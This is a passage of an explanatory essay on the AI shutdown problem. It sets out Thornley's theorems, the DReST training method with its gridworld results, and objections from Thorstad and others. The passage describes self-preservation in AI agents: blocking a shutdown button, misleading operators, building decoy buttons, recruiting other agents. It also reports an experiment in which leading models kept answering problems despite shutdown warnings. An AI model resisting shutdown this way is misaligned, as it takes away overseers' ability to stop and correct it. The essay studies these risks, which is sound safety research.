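- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, apart from the effects.
- It doesn't care about shifts of probability between prospects that it finds equally good.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

An agent that meets these conditions and prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers to shut down, it will reliably try to cause one.

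The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have one of these preferences. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it prefers more discoveries to fewer in episodes of the same length. Consider six short episodes, in which it discovers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 facts respectively, and six long ones with the same numbers. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, each short episode can tie with at most one long episode. The agent therefore has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 comparisons between a short and a long episode, and the button matters to it in each of these.

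According to the Third Theorem, more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, and is indifferent between shutting down immediately and running one more step while discovering nothing. It would then give up the 50 facts at step 1 to keep running and discover 101 at step 2, rather than discover the 50 and shut down at step 2.

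The conditions do not include time consistency. The closest one requires the agent to foresee its next choice, and a sophisticated policy meets that condition even when its discounting makes it time-inconsistent.

Thornley concludes that operators can be sure an agent will leave the button alone only if they are sure that it violates one of the conditions. One could train the agent to dislike manipulating the button. But an agent that has learned not to block access to the button might still mislead its operators, build a decoy button or recruit other agents to help. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it when it has a lot to gain. An impatient agent would give up less to manipulate the button, but it would also be less useful. Developers of language-model agents mostly train them without discounting, which favours patience.

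Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions how much follows from a preference for continuing. His dog would rather eat something unpleasant it has found than leave it, but drops it when he asks. Thorstad explains this by distinguishing what the dog prefers in general from what it prefers given the request. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running unless asked to stop. It would then obey a request to stop, but might still prefer that nobody made one, just as a dog can learn to eat where its owner won't see.

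### Agents with no preference about when they stop

In the companion essay *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. A person may be unable to rank a career as an accountant against one as a clown, and a slightly higher salary for one may not change that. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. His agent would have preferences between episodes of the same length, so it could still do useful work, but it would have a gap between any two episodes that end in shutdown at different times.

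Suppose an agent can leave the button alone or block it.

| Action | Points if shutdown comes early | Points if shutdown comes late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected points blocks the button. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each shutdown time. Leaving the button alone gives one more point than blocking it in both cases, so the agent leaves it alone. This works as long as the agent always loses something by resisting shutdown, such as time or energy.

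One drawback of the design is that the agent would steal $2 instead of earning $1 even if stealing raised its chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%, because it ignores how stealing affects when it is shut down. Thornley accepts this, since an agent that avoided stealing to delay its shutdown would block the button for the same reason. Operators could then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing. The agent might also block the button by accident, for example by building a lemonade stand on top of it.

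### Training with DReST

Thornley identifies a gap by the agent's behaviour. If it sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other, it lacks a preference between them. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train this behaviour with a method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays a series of short episodes in the same environment, and its reward falls each time it repeats an episode length:

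reward for a coin = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here c is the value of the coin, i is the current episode's position in the series, and N is the number of earlier episodes that had the same length. There are k possible lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in an episode of the chosen length, and λ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent chooses between two lengths in each of two episodes and always collects everything available, with λ = 0.9. The first episode gives a reward of 1. The second gives 0.9^0.5 ≈ 0.949 if the agent chooses the same length again and 0.9^(−0.5) ≈ 1.054 if it chooses the other. An agent that always chooses the same length gets 1.949 in total, and one that tosses a coin each time gets 2.001 on average. An agent that remembered the first episode could alternate lengths and get 2.054, so the designers make sure it can't tell the episodes apart. Like the absent-minded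 driver, the agent then does best by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises the DReST return over more than one episode chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible at each length.

They tested this in gridworlds with coins and a button that delays the end of the episode. In their main example, the most valuable coin within reach is worth 2 in a short episode and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with an ordinary reward and ten with DReST, for 131,072 episodes each.

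| Reward | Neutrality (1 = both lengths equally often) | Usefulness (share of the coin value available for the chosen length) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button to delay shutdown, and the DReST agents pressed it about half the time. The DReST agents' neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth 1 and the other was worth anything from 0.1 to 10.

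The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary ones, and Thornley and colleagues conclude that making an agent safe to shut down sacrifices little in their setting. But their usefulness score ignores the value an agent loses by choosing a short episode. In the example, an agent that takes the best coin for each length and chooses lengths equally often collects 2.5 on average, while one that always delays shutdown collects 3. Thornley and colleagues define the score this way on purpose, because they don't want the agent to prefer long episodes. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance.

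The results don't show whether a DReST agent would resist shutdown. The agents kept a separate set of action probabilities for each situation, so the experiment couldn't test how a neural network would generalise. They also couldn't give anything up to change the chance of shutdown. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses at random between two trajectory lengths wouldn't sacrifice anything to shift the odds, just as it would make little sense to toss a coin voluntarily and then pay to bias it. The argument is plausible, but they call their detailed version somewhat speculative and plan to test it in environments that involve chance. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues have since applied DReST to agents with neural networks, also in gridworlds.

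*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that leading models fail to sample properly from simple distributions when asked. When writing multiple-choice questions, for example, they strongly favour C as the correct answer. This doesn't show that DReST would fail, because DReST adjusts the model's probabilities directly through training and doesn't rely on asking. But a model could learn to choose evenly in its training tasks and go back to a favourite option elsewhere.

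### Money pumps

A standard objection to incomplete preferences is that an agent with gaps can end up with something worse than it started with. Suppose an agent prefers a long episode with 3 points to a long episode with 2, and has a gap between each of these and some short episode. It may swap the 3-point episode for the short one, and then the short one for the 2-point episode. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with one point fewer. If training removes this kind of waste, it might also remove the gaps.

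Thornley and Sami Petersen reply that an agent can keep its gaps and avoid such losses by choosing the right policy. One such policy is to refuse anything worse than an option the agent has already given up. The agent in the example would then keep the short episode. This makes it resolute, since its choice depends on what it turned down earlier as well as on what is available now.

But the rule makes the agent behave as though it preferred the short episode to the 2-point one. Thornley grants that an agent facing a wide enough variety of choices would eventually behave as if its preferences were complete, and leaves open how serious this is. He also notes that an agent has a reason to protect its preferences but no similar reason to protect the gaps in them. He tentatively answers that closing a gap would use up resources without earning more points for any given shutdown time, so the agent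 would choose not to. This helps only if training has already taught the agent to compare options separately for each shutdown time.

### Whether trained networks pursue reward

Some researchers argue that a reward function doesn't give a trained network its goal. In a policy-gradient update, the reward scales the change to the network, so they say it often works like a learning rate that varies across the training data. It shapes the network's behavior, but the network doesn't need to represent the reward or try to get more of it. If they are right, counting the reward functions whose optimal policies accept correction would reveal little about how a trained network behaves.

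Defenders of the argument can reply that it doesn't depend on the reward. Soares and colleagues consider whatever utility function the agent ends up with, and they expect programmers to get it wrong. Thornley models an agent that has finished training, without using a reward function. In the companion essay, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, however training produced that disposition. An agent good enough to finish long tasks has to choose reliably between many outcomes, and according to his theorems, agents with such preferences tend to try to influence whether they are shut down.

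An agent's reliable choices between results of a task don't determine how it will respond to a shutdown order. Thorstad points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying in operation could serve one goal and conflict with the rest. Predicting whether an agent will resist requires knowing its goals and how it weighs them.

Thorstad looks most closely at an experiment that fits either view. Schlatter and colleagues told 13 models to solve a series of maths problems, and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 still answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown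 priority over every other instruction. Researchers at DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. An agent with a fixed aim of staying in operation shouldn't be so sensitive to wording, which suggests that the models were mostly trying to reconcile conflicting instructions. But Schlatter and colleagues used a single task in which continuing did no harm, and the three models that resisted most were also the most capable.

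The two sides disagree about the fourth premise, particularly its assumptions about the agent's preferences. Soares et al. and Thornley expect an agent that becomes competent at long tasks to also develop preferences about being stopped or changed, and expect these preferences to guide it even in situations that training never covered. Their critics don't think anyone has shown that training produces such preferences.
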